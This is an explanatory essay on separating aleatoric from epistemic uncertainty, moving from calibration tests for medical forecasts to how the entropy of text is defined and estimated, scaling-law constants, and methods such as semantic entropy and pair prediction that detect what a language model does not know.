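At Sam's hospital, for example, 200 of the 1,000 patients died, including 100 of the 250 smokers. A program that gives every patient a 20% chance of dying gets the total right. But a test that outputs 1 only for smokers who die does so for 10% of the real patients and, on average, 5% of the simulated ones, so the program fails if ε is 1%.

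Forecasting 40% for smokers and 13.3% for everyone else fixes this. The new forecasts fail a similar test for people who exercise. That test outputs 1 for 4% of the real patients and about 6.7% of the simulated ones. A program that uses a separate frequency for each of the four combinations of smoking and exercise passes both tests.

Dwork and colleagues use much the same method to construct forecasts. They search for a test that the forecasts fail, adjust the forecasts in the direction the test reveals, and repeat. Each adjustment makes at least a minimum amount of progress, so the process must end. If the tests use only the patients, their outcomes and the forecasts for them, the size of the finished program depends on the complexity of the tests and on ε, however complicated the real causes of death are.

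They imagine a medical board that could also question the program about patients who are not in the records, or read its code, and so run much stronger tests. Under an unproved assumption about how hard a certain counting problem is, they show that for some kinds of outcome no comparably efficient program can pass even efficient tests of this sort. They conclude that auditors should at least be able to question risk-scoring programs.

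Forecasts can pass the tests without being true. Suppose half of the patients are certain to die and the other half are certain to live, but no efficient program can tell them apart. A forecast of 50% for everyone passes every efficient test that sees only the patients and their outcomes, so no observer in the class can distinguish the deaths from coin tosses. Dwork and colleagues accept that a model learned this way can be incorrect without any efficient inspection revealing it.

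An incorrect model may still be good enough for making decisions. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability is the output of some prediction method, even the 1/6 for a fair die. In his view, probabilities are for predicting how many events in a set will occur. He proves that if forecasts get this number right within every group of events that matter equally to someone, they also correctly predict how well that person will do overall.

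For instance, an insurer that pays $10,000 for each death can use the flat 20% forecast, which correctly predicts a total of $2 million for Sam's hospital. If smokers' policies pay $20,000 instead, the same forecast predicts $2.5 million, but the insurer has to pay $3 million. The insurer would then need forecasts that pass the test for smokers, though it still wouldn't need to know any patient's true risk.

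### Whether tests could replace the split

*A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes giving up the two categories. It argues that they imply a goal for learning, and a way of defining and measuring epistemic uncertainty, that do not match what machine-learning researchers actually do. Its alternative treats forecasts as prices for bets, and it has two main requirements:

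1. Nobody can combine bets at the forecaster's prices into a guaranteed profit.
2. A gambler with limited information, called the Sceptic, cannot exploit the prices.

Suppose a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of heads for the coin that alternates between heads and tails. A Sceptic who knows whether each toss is odd- or even-numbered can double her money every time, turning $1 into $1,024 in ten tosses. A Sceptic who has to bet the same fraction of his money on the same face every time gradually loses it. The forecaster is therefore reliable relative to the second Sceptic but not the first. Calibration is likewise relative to a class of tests, like those of Dwork and colleagues.

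One advantage of this proposal is that a hospital can check whether forecasts pass a test, whereas it can never check whether they match each patient's true probability. The proposal also makes reliability depend on the hypothesis class, the Sceptic and the data that actually occurred, which is close to saying that it depends on the observer.

But giving up the split would also mean giving up the useful question of what the forecaster should do next. Imagine three people who each give a 50% probability and whose forecasts pass every available test. One is predicting a fair coin toss, one is predicting the right button of Young's box after pressing only the left one, and one is predicting a digit of π without time to calculate it. The person with the box should look for someone who can press the right button, and the person with π should ask for more time. Neither extra data nor extra time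 would help the person with the coin, at least with ordinary equipment. Because their test results are the same, they can't decide what to do from those results alone.

Supporters of the proposal could answer by comparing Sceptics. A Sceptic who can press the right button would win every bet about the box, and one with a computer would win every bet about π. Neither would gain an advantage over the person with the coin. This comparison restores most of what people wanted from the split and makes clear whose knowledge counts. But somebody still has to decide how well equipped the second Sceptic should be, which is another form of the problem of choosing Z.

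## Whether text has a true distribution

Young chose all the probabilities for his box, so he could calculate the uncertainty about it exactly. Nobody chose probabilities for text, but the theory behind language models usually assumes they exist.

A *language model* is a program that assigns probabilities to the next *token*, a word or part of a word, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text, if the model also assigns a probability to the text ending at each point. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what can go wrong, using the example of a coin that lands heads forever if its first toss is heads. Half of the probability then belongs to a sequence that never ends, so the finite sequences together have only the other half.

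*An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) spells out the usual assumption. Training texts are samples from a "data distribution" that nobody can access directly, and learning means making the model's distribution more like it. If this distribution p exists, a model q has an average loss on new text of

E[log₂ 1/q] = H(p) + D(p‖q)

When a model q predicts texts drawn from a distribution p, its average log loss is H(p) + D(p‖q). H(p) is the entropy of p, and D(p‖q), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the extra loss from predicting with q instead of p. The divergence is never negative, so learning could not bring the average loss below H(p), which would be the aleatoric part. But calculating H(p) requires specifying p first.

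### Frequencies in a corpus

The simplest candidate for p is the set of frequencies in a fixed collection of text. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible strings of 20 tokens. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains at most 10 trillion of these strings. Most of the others are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ sensible strings, ten million times as many as the corpus could contain.

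We can therefore infer little about how likely a string is from a frequency of zero. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) compares two strings that have probably never occurred in any sample of English. One describes a pond full of Diet Coke, and the other is a jumble containing non-words such as "liberationing". Most people would call the first far more probable, but both have a frequency of zero.

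Frequencies are also a poor guide for strings that do occur. A passage of 20 tokens will often appear only once in the corpus, so the token that follows it has a frequency of 100%. By this definition, most text has almost no aleatoric uncertainty after the first sentence or so. Sam's doctor had the same problem when she narrowed his group until it contained only him.

Kim and Kang (2024), in *A Theory of Machine Learning*, defend a version of this candidate. Their "ideal corpus" contains every sequence of words that people have used to communicate up to a given time, and they define the true probability of a word as its frequency after the preceding words in that corpus. This makes p a fact about the world that somebody could in principle find by counting. But even if 100 billion people had each produced 10,000 words a day for 50 years, the total would be about 2 × 10¹⁹ words, fewer than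 the 10²⁰ sensible strings. Kim and Kang accept that the corpus is finite, and they distinguish the probability of a sentence that people have used from that of an arbitrary sequence, which a language model also has to handle.

### Texts people might write

Another candidate is a wider population that includes texts people might have written but didn't. The pond of Diet Coke could then have a probability above zero. But somebody has to decide which people and which years to include, and whether to count text written by language models.

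Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, show how much the choice of training data can affect predictions of people's income from US census data. They trained one model on data from 2017 and another on data from 2014 to 2017, and tested both on data from 2018. For about 10% of the people, the two predictions differed by at least 10%. The models were about equally accurate overall, so the test scores could not show which period was the right one to learn from.

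They conclude that true data-generating distributions do not exist, at least for predictions about people, but accept them as a useful idealisation for things like roulette wheels. Defenders of true distributions could reply that p is objective once somebody has fixed the population. That works for the population of Ohio, which an official can count, but nobody can count texts that were never written, so p for text has to come from a theory of how people write.

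### A community's replies

Counting works better if many people respond to the same prompt. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, use a survey of American adults to imagine a model that answers a question about the Earth's shape with "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%. The entropy of this distribution, 0.92 bits, seems a reasonable measure of how uncertain we should be about the next respondent's answer, but it doesn't measure uncertainty about the Earth's shape. In a survey of astronomers, the entropy would be close to zero.

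Researchers could also show a thousand people the first half of an email and ask each for the next word. The answers would form a real distribution with usable frequencies, but it would describe what those people think the writer would say, which might be quite different from what the writer has in mind. If the researchers asked for several sentences instead, hardly any two people would write the same reply, so the frequencies would again be unusable.

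### One author's tendencies

We could instead define p by what a particular author would tend to write, given what she knows and intends. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, build the distribution of a whole corpus out of such tendencies:

p(z) = E[p(z | w)]

Here z is a text, w is what its author believes, and the average is over the authors who contribute to the corpus. In the paper's example, "We swung our swords" is more probable if the author is a legendary Viking than if he is reviewing a coffee maker. A language model is trained only on the texts, so w is a latent variable.

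Suppose half of the authors in a corpus are British and write "colour" 99% of the time, and the other half are American and write "color" 99% of the time. Z could then be the author's nationality. A reader who knows nothing about the author has 1 bit of uncertainty about the spelling, of which 0.08 bits are aleatoric and 0.92 bits are epistemic and come from not knowing the author's nationality. After the reader sees the author write "colour" once, the epistemic part falls to 0.06 bits.

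The example works because it includes only one fact about the author. The next word is practically certain if w also includes the sentence she has already composed in her head, but many words are possible if w includes only her nationality and the subject. The propensity theorists faced the same choice about which features of a coin toss to include. Each author also writes most passages only once, so we can't use frequencies to decide how much w should include.

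Authors' tendencies seem to best explain the patterns in text, and a community's replies are the easiest to count. But either one defines a distribution only once we specify a description of the author or a group.

### Chomsky's objection

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the probabilities of sentences were not a good way to study language. He was criticising Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had approximated English with models that predict each letter or word from the previous few. Bialek (2002), in *Thinking about the brain*, summarises Chomsky's case:

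1. How often people use a word or phrase has nothing to do with its significance.
2. Words can depend on others any distance away, so no model that looks back only a fixed number of words is adequate.
3. If such a model ranks sentences by probability, it will mix grammatical and ungrammatical ones.

Bialek replies that the last two points count against particular approximations, not against the idea of a distribution. Physicists have approximations that fail even for systems that do have probability distributions. He also warns against confusing how often a sentence appeared in past examples with a learner's estimate of its probability. Anyone estimating the distribution of people's heights will give some probability to heights between those in the sample, and a language learner can likewise give some probability to new sentences.

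LeBrun and colleagues tested how well neural networks learn the true probabilities of sentences. They trained the network GPT2-medium on 1.5 million English sentences and used it to generate an artificial language. Because this network defined the language, they could calculate each sentence's true probability. New networks trained on a million of these sentences underestimated the probability of other sentences from the language, especially rare ones, and overestimated the probability of scrambled sentences. More training data reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

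These networks are small by today's standards, but they make the kind of errors we would expect from Chomsky's third point. The experiment also needed a language with known probabilities. The researchers write that the true distribution of English is unknown, so people usually check a model's average performance on text it was not trained on.

Merrill and colleagues have an answer to Chomsky's point about significance. They assume idealised speakers who pick sentences at random from those they believe. They prove that sentence x implies sentence y exactly when such speakers, having said x, are as likely to say y next as to repeat x. Speakers who say "John has at least two cats" are as likely to say next that he has at least one cat as to repeat themselves, since they believe both sentences. Speakers who say that he has at least one cat are less likely to say next that he has at least two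 than to repeat themselves, because some of them believe that he has exactly one.

They prove a similar result for speakers who balance being informative against being brief. So the probabilities of sentences can carry information about meaning, even if the frequency of a single sentence does not. But the proofs assume perfect knowledge of p. They estimate that applying their test by counting would take about 10 billion sentences to compare four-word sentences, and about 10¹⁷ to compare ten-word ones. The larger number is about ten million times the size of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

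### Shannon's guessing game

In 1951 Shannon tried to measure the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter of a passage from the letters before it. They kept guessing until they were right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. Someone who guessed in exactly the same way could reconstruct the passage from these numbers, so the numbers contain all of its information.

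Suppose that a guesser is right on the first guess 70% of the time, and on the second, third and fourth guesses 10% of the time each. These numbers are compatible with different amounts of uncertainty:

- The guesser may be in the same position at every letter, with one candidate at 70% and three at 10%. The entropy is then 1.36 bits per letter.
- The guesser may be certain of 60% of the letters and completely torn between four candidates for the rest. The entropy is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 bits per letter.

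Shannon proved that these are the extreme cases. The upper bound holds for any guesser, but the lower bound assumes a guesser who always tries letters in order of their true probability. For people who had seen the previous 100 letters, his bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

A guesser who knew little English would need more guesses and so produce a higher upper bound, while the author of the passage might need only one guess per letter. Later experimenters asked people to bet on the next letter, which gives tighter bounds because the size of a bet shows how confident they are.

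Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, had language models play a version of Shannon's guessing game. A model gives a probability to every possible token, so there is no need to count guesses. Its average loss on real text, E[log₂ 1/q], where q is the probability it gave to the actual next token, is an upper bound on the entropy. Shannon thought the entropy per letter levelled off after about 100 letters of context. The models' losses at that length were within his bounds, but on web pages they kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context tested.

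This decline occurred partly because the models could predict a growing share of tokens almost with certainty. The murderer's name on the last page of a detective novel may be easy to predict for someone who has read the whole book, but not for someone who has seen only the last 100 letters.

English also varies by genre. Poems were harder to predict than Wikipedia articles or web pages, and their losses did seem to level off. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether the poems themselves or the models' training data caused this. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly on web pages at long contexts. This is reassuring, but Young's ensembles showed that models can agree closely and still be wrong.

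The entropy per character could keep declining until it approaches zero, as some researchers have conjectured. Scheibner and colleagues also consider an explanation in which each text has a latent variable, such as its topic, that a longer context reveals. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) models the slow decline at long contexts as uncertainty about an "effective grammar". If an explanation like this is correct, some of what looks like chance to a reader with a short context is due to what the reader doesn't know about the text as a whole.

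### The constant in scaling laws

Researchers often read another number as the irreducible randomness of text. *Scaling laws* are formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from. The best-known formula comes from a 2022 study at DeepMind, which trained more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of adjustable weights in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results. As N and D grow without limit, the last two terms shrink to zero, leaving only E. If the largest imaginable model matched the true distribution exactly, E would be that distribution's entropy, H(p).

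The 2022 estimate of E was 1.69 nats per token, or about 2.4 bits, which is the uncertainty of a choice between 5.4 equally likely tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. Without the original data, they recovered 240 results from the colours and positions of points in one of the 2022 study's graphs. They estimated E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early.

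The two sets of fitted values give different splits for Chinchilla, the study's main model, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Share of that loss above E | 12% | 8% |

The predicted losses differ by less than 3%, but the share that a bigger model with more data could remove falls by a third.

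No one can train an infinitely large model, so E is always an extrapolation. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows how unreliable such extrapolations can be. On artificial data, two curves both had fitting errors within 1% of the best possible, but far beyond the range of the data, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of about 75. In a simpler example, the combinations of constants that fitted well formed a long, curved region, because a higher E can be offset by a steeper fall towards it.

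The remaining loss is also hard to divide between the model's size and its data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) examines experiments in which every model gets the same number of training tokens per weight, often 20. The model-size term A/N^α and the data term B/D^β then shrink almost in step, so it is hard to tell from the results how much of the loss comes from each. This matters for anyone deciding whether to enlarge the model class or collect more text. A simpler formula that combines the two terms can still be fitted reliably.

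Even a perfect estimate of E would not be the entropy of English, for several reasons:

- **Tokeniser.** The program that divides text into tokens affects the loss per token. If text has 0.5 bits of uncertainty per character, tokens that average four characters have 2 bits each and tokens that average five have 2.5.
- **Corpus.** A model trained and tested on poems would probably have a higher constant than one trained and tested on encyclopedia articles.
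- **Context.** If a model can look back only 2,000 tokens, its constant includes uncertainty that a longer context would remove.
- **Model class.** The formula describes a family of models trained in a particular way, so E may include errors that a better design would avoid, like the error left by a straight line fitted to a curve.

### Scoring predictions on unseen text

People who build language models can do a lot without a true distribution. If they test models q and r on the same new texts, the one with the lower average loss is the better predictor of those texts. Even if p exists, nobody needs to know its entropy to compare them, because H(p) is part of both losses and cancels:

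E[log₂ 1/q] − E[log₂ 1/r] = D(p‖q) − D(p‖r)

Höltgen and Williamson show that learning theory can also do without p. Suppose there are 2,000 texts and a model makes a mistake on 600 of them. In about 95% of the ways to divide the texts into two halves, the error rates in the halves differ by at most 4 percentage points. This follows from counting the divisions and doesn't assume that the texts came from a distribution. They prove a more general result about choosing a model from a class, which limits how often the chosen model's error on the training texts will be a poor guide to its error on the rest.

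The count does not guarantee that the actual division is typical. If the training texts come from 2025 and the new ones from 2026, it may be very untypical. Somebody has to judge that the texts are exchangeable, in de Finetti's sense. Höltgen and Williamson accept that giving every division the same probability is an additional assumption. They advise saying explicitly which population a model is for.

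The best argument for keeping p is that average scores can hide errors in individual probabilities. LeBrun and colleagues needed the true probabilities to discover that their networks underestimated the probability of rare sentences. But we can find some of these errors without p by checking a model's predictions against frequencies in groups of similar cases, as with the smokers at Sam's hospital.

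Scoring models on unseen text is enough to choose between them, but it does not determine how much of the remaining loss is aleatoric. A predictor that happened to give every token in the test a probability of 100% would have zero loss. To get a more useful minimum, we have to limit the predictor's context, model class, computing power and training data, which amounts to specifying an observer. The minimum then has a definite value for a given population of texts, even if nobody can calculate it.

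### What people write and what happens

Even a perfect model of text would not automatically give the probabilities of events. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a coin that is biased towards heads. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time, and that people writing about coin tosses mention heads 80% of the time. There are then three reasonable probabilities for the word "heads":

| What the model is doing | Probability of "heads" |
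|---|---|
| Continuing a text about a coin toss as people would | 80% |
| Guessing the result, to be right as often as possible | 100% |
| Matching how often the coin lands heads | 70% |

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, always guessing heads is right 70% of the time. Guessing heads at random 70% of the time, and tails otherwise, is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A good guesser's answers therefore vary less than the coin's results.

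People don't report every event faithfully and equally often, so the frequencies of statements in text don't match the frequencies of events. Wagner and Abend cite a study in which language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. One event can also have many descriptions. The probability of a coin landing on heads is divided between "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads", and it is unclear how to treat "probably heads".

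In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to continue text from a large corpus, so its token probabilities estimate how people write. Later stages change what those probabilities stand for. Developers train the model on examples of helpful answers, which come from a different distribution, and then often use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for good answers.

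A reward applies to one answer at a time, so the model would earn the most by always giving the best answer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier distribution. With the most common penalty, the ideal probability of an answer is proportional to

p₀ × e^(r/β)

where p₀ is its earlier probability, r is its average reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the model starts at 80% for heads and earns 1 for each correct guess, so that r is 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails. If β is 1, the probability of heads rises to 86%. If β is 0.1, it rises to 99.5%. The coin is the same in both cases, but the developers have chosen different penalties.

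Many researchers have found that models trained to answer questions give their answers higher token probabilities than the rate at which those answers are correct, and call the models overconfident. Wagner and Abend call this comparison a category error, since an accurate model that is only 60% sure of somebody's birth date should still give that date every time. They seem right about what token probabilities mean, but these probabilities could still help estimate a model's ignorance, because they may be lower for answers that are more often wrong.

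Wagner and Abend propose that the model write the probability as part of its answer, which they call *second-order prediction*. For the biased coin, it would write that heads has a probability of 70%. Training for accuracy then doesn't push the model to exaggerate, because 70% is the accurate answer. The model can write "70%" with a token probability near 100% and still express its uncertainty about the coin.

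The same method works for the question about the Earth. A model that copies the survey will give about one user in ten the answer that the Earth is flat, without mentioning that most people disagree. Wagner and Abend would prefer every user to get an answer that covers the majority's belief, the minority's disagreement, and the scientific evidence's support for one side. The model could give this same answer every time, which would reduce the entropy of its replies to zero without hiding the disagreement.

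They acknowledge that the probabilities models write out are often poorly calibrated, but cite work in which written probabilities did better than token probabilities. Listing probabilities is also impractical for long outputs such as stories. They regard both problems as limits of present models that further training could reduce, whereas removing a bias towards "heads" from the token probabilities would require changing the training data or the loss.

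## Whether a language model can tell its ignorance from a question with many answers

Suppose someone asks a language model ten times to name a city in France, and it answers Paris four times, Lyon three times and Marseille three times. They then ask it ten times when a little-known painter was born, and it answers 1871 four times, 1874 three times and 1880 three times. Both sets of answers have an entropy of 1.57 bits, even though all three cities are correct and at most one of the years is.

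The years scatter because the model lacks a fact, so the uncertainty is epistemic. The cities would scatter even if the model had complete information about France, because people asked to name a city give different answers.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they called *confabulations*. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may give the right protein variant on one try and a wrong one on the next. The entropy of the exact wordings is a poor warning sign, because it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Their method measures the spread of meanings instead:

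1. The model answers the same question ten times, choosing its tokens at random according to their probabilities.
2. A second language model compares the answers. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question.
3. The probability of a cluster is the total probability of the answers in it. If the token probabilities are not available, the share of the ten answers that fall in the cluster works about as well.
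4. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the clusters.

If a model uses five wordings equally often and they all mean Paris, the wordings have an entropy of 2.32 bits but the semantic entropy is zero.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of a model and a question set. The sets covered subjects such as trivia and biology and included reference answers. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. For the entropy of the wordings, the figure was 69%. The clustering sometimes went wrong. For a question about when BSkyB launched its digital service, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different clusters, so the model appeared uncertain.

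A model that always gave the same wrong year would have a semantic entropy of zero, so the method misses consistent errors. Farquhar and colleagues also say they do not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The distinction mattered little for their questions, most of which had one right answer. But Paris and Lyon mean different things, so after clustering by meaning, the answers naming French cities still have the same entropy, 1.57 bits, as the answers giving the painter's birth year.

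### What the answers alone cannot show

In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues proved that no formula can tell a model's ignorance from a question with many answers if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to its answers. They define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's.

Suppose a model gives each of four answers a probability of 25%. If the true distribution is also 25% each, the divergence between the two is zero and the model has nothing left to learn. If only one of the answers is right, the divergence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only those probabilities gives the same result.

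The proof also helps explain why such methods do well on standard tests. If a question has a single right answer, the divergence is log₂ 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely gives every answer, including the right one, a low probability. High entropy therefore guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, but only when the question has a single right answer.

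To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions whose right answers have known probabilities. They derived the probabilities by counting how often English Wikipedia supports each answer. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so they set the true distribution at 67% and 33%. They did this for 468 questions from *MAQA* (2024), a collection of questions with several right answers, and for 2,553 from an older collection of ambiguous questions.

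They then checked how often each method correctly ranked two questions by the model's epistemic uncertainty. Guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover three families of open models, each before and after training to follow instructions.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
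| A small network trained on the model's internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The smaller fall in the last column fits an earlier result. *MAQA* found that the older collection harmed uncertainty methods less, and attributed this to most of that collection's questions really having one answer.

With a corpus as the reference, a model that names Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% of the time has 1.27 bits of epistemic uncertainty by this definition, although all its answers are right. Training models to give good answers can make them favour one answer in this way, so the choice of reference may explain some of the poor scores. It cannot explain all of them, because models without such training also scored close to 0.5 on the questions with several right answers. Tomov and colleagues got similar distributions from two other corpora, but acknowledge that nobody has shown that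 models approach these frequencies as their training data grow.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoided using frequencies by accepting any right answer. They made 539 sets of three related questions, one with a single right answer, one with several, and one that leaves out too much for anyone to answer it without asking for clarification. To make a version with several right answers, for example, they changed a question about the two main factions in the English Civil War to ask for only one of them. GPT-5 rewrote the questions, and human annotators checked and corrected them using web searches.

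The researchers tested sixteen methods on four open models and GPT-4.1. They scored each method by how well it picked out the worst answers for rejection, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random. All sixteen methods scored lower on questions with several right answers than on questions with one. Semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and asking the model to state its confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26.

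These drops are smaller than those Tomov and colleagues found, perhaps because the task was easier. A method only had to identify wrong answers, not measure how far the model was from a whole distribution.

### Predicting answers in pairs

A student who knows the answer to an exam question gains nothing by looking at a neighbour's paper. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Experts Don't Cheat* to measure what a model does not know. They train the model to predict two people's answers to the same question, and give it the first answer when it predicts the second.

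If two people are each asked to name a city in France and the first says Lyon, that barely helps to predict what the second will say. But if they are asked what year a painter was born, both know, and the first says 1874, the second will say 1874 too. The first answer would not help a model that could already give the year.

As with the coins earlier, only predictions about pairs reveal the difference. Someone who knows a coin is fair expects two tosses to match half the time, while someone who knows only that it is two-headed or two-tailed expects them to match every time.

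For exchangeable tosses, the covariance between two results equalled the epistemic variance. The same holds for two people's answers, and the reason takes only a few steps. Let Y₁ be 1 if the first person gives a particular answer and 0 otherwise, and let Y₂ be the same for the second person. Let θ be the true probability that a person gives this answer, which the model may not know. For a given θ, the two people answer independently, so the probability that both give the answer is θ². Averaging over the values of θ that are possible as far as the model can tell gives

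Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Y₁Y₂] − E[Y₁]E[Y₂] = E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = Var(θ)

Var(θ) is the epistemic term in the variance formula, because θ is the expected value of Y for someone who knows the true probability. For the fair coin, the covariance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For the coin with two identical faces, it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is the whole variance of the toss.

The method needs training data with two answers to each question, given independently by the people or process that the model is supposed to predict. Asking the model twice doesn't work, because it would generate both answers separately from the same probabilities, so their covariance would be zero for the painter as well as for the cities. Two copies of the same web page don't work either, because they would make even "Name a city in France" look like a question with one answer.

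Once trained, the model no longer needs an answer from a second person. Johnson and colleagues divide the probability the model first gives an answer by the probability it gives after being shown that answer as if it came from someone else. Suppose the model first gives both "Lyon" and "1874" a probability of 30%. The probability of "Lyon" stays at 30% after the model is shown that answer, so the ratio is 1. The probability of "1874" rises to 100% when the model is shown it, which makes the ratio 0.3.

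They proved that, if the predictions about pairs are calibrated, the share of the model's answers that the people would never give is at most 1 minus the average ratio. For answers like 1874 this limit is 70%, and a year with a probability of 30% is also wrong 70% of the time.

In one experiment, networks had to predict what fraction of people would choose each label for a small photograph. At least 50 people had labelled each photograph, and their answers served as the reference. The best network trained on pairs estimated its average squared error at 0.054, and the true figure was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks estimated 0.014, but its true error was 0.053. When the researchers scrambled part of each image and added more categories, the ensemble's true error rose to 0.148 while its estimate stayed at 0.014. The network trained on pairs estimated 0.153, and its true error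 was 0.150.

Pairs can also reveal errors caused by too simple a model. The observer in an earlier example could fit only straight lines to a curve, with an error of 0.089 from the wrong shape and 0.01 from noise. With two independent readings at each point, the observer could multiply the two errors and average the products. The noise in the two readings is unrelated, so it averages out and leaves 0.089. The observer would then know that a better model could remove most of the error, even if they couldn't build one.

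Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number" or a spelling of the digit, generated by a program with access to the digits. The model had not learned the 2,506th digit. When the researchers showed it a statement that spelled this digit as "seven", the probability it gave to that statement rose about tenfold, which correctly suggested that it didn't know the digit. The ratio identified false statements at least as well as the other methods they tried, including one that clustered answers by meaning. In rare cases, though, a malformed statement produced a ratio of 10,000 or more, even though the ratio should never exceed 1. Calibrated predictions about pairs of answers are hard to learn when the answers are whole sentences.

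What counts as ignorance here depends on who gives the answers. If both people in each pair guess the painter's birth year, their guesses will usually differ, and a model trained on them will treat the birth year as a question with many answers, like the one about French cities.

### A larger model as the reference

Most passages have only one recorded continuation, the one their author wrote. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger model as a substitute for the truth. In the paper's example, the word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is practically fixed, while many words could follow "Vänern is".

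They looked for places in a text where a model with 7 billion parameters had between 2 and 3 bits of uncertainty about the next token. They labelled this uncertainty epistemic if a model with 30 or 65 billion parameters was almost certain of the token, and aleatoric if the larger model also had between 2 and 3 bits of uncertainty.

They then trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the small model's internal activity alone. On Wikipedia articles written after both models' training, it ranked an epistemic token above an aleatoric one at least 93% of the time, compared with 54% for the small model's own entropy. The same classifier scored between 79% and 88% on computer code, European Parliament debates and question-and-answer forums, so it had learned more than patterns specific to Wikipedia. The task was easier than it would be in practice because the researchers left out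 tokens between the two groups. When they included those tokens, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

A second method needed no training and resembled pair prediction. The researchers added one of the small model's guesses for the next token to a copy of the prompt, then put that copy before the original prompt as if it came from another document. They expected the model to copy the guess if it lacked knowledge and to ignore it if many continuations were possible. The method scored about 70% for the 7-billion-parameter model but hardly better than chance for Pythia, another family of models.

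Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model is sometimes ignorant too, and that their labels then count ignorance as chance. Relabeling with a still larger model would move some of those tokens into the epistemic group, though the small model would be as ignorant as before.

The example of the painter shows how much depends on the reference. Suppose a parish register lists the year as 1871, half of the web pages about the painter give 1871 and the other half give 1874, and the model assigns each year a probability of 50%.

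| Source of the reference answers | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| People who have read the register | 0 | 1 |
| People who each consult one web page at random | 1 | 0 |
| Counts of the web pages | 1 | 0 |
| A larger model that is certain of 1871 | 0 | 1 |
| A larger model that is also torn between the years | 1 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row. In these experiments "ignorance" means lacking information that the reference has, so they cannot detect ignorance that the model and the reference share.

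### Asking whether the question or the model is at fault

Some questions have several possible answers only because they are ambiguous. Suppose a model has learned the birth years of two people called John Smith, who were born in different years, and a user asks when John Smith was born. If the model gives each year a probability of 50%, it has 1 bit of uncertainty, which disappears once the user says which one they mean.

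*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* proposes measuring ambiguity by this average fall in entropy after clarification. Earlier researchers had called the same quantity aleatoric, because the ambiguity comes from the question. The paper objects that this uncertainty is reducible, since a user can remove it with one reply. It also treats ambiguity as relative to the interpreter, so the question might not be ambiguous for a model that had information about only one John Smith.

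In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify the source of their uncertainty when asked directly. They gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and told them to answer, to report that the question was unclear or incomplete, or to report that the answer was beyond their abilities. Existing datasets determined which questions counted as unanswerable. Each model's own wrong answers and refusals determined which answerable questions counted as beyond it, so the same olympiad problem could be beyond one model and not another.

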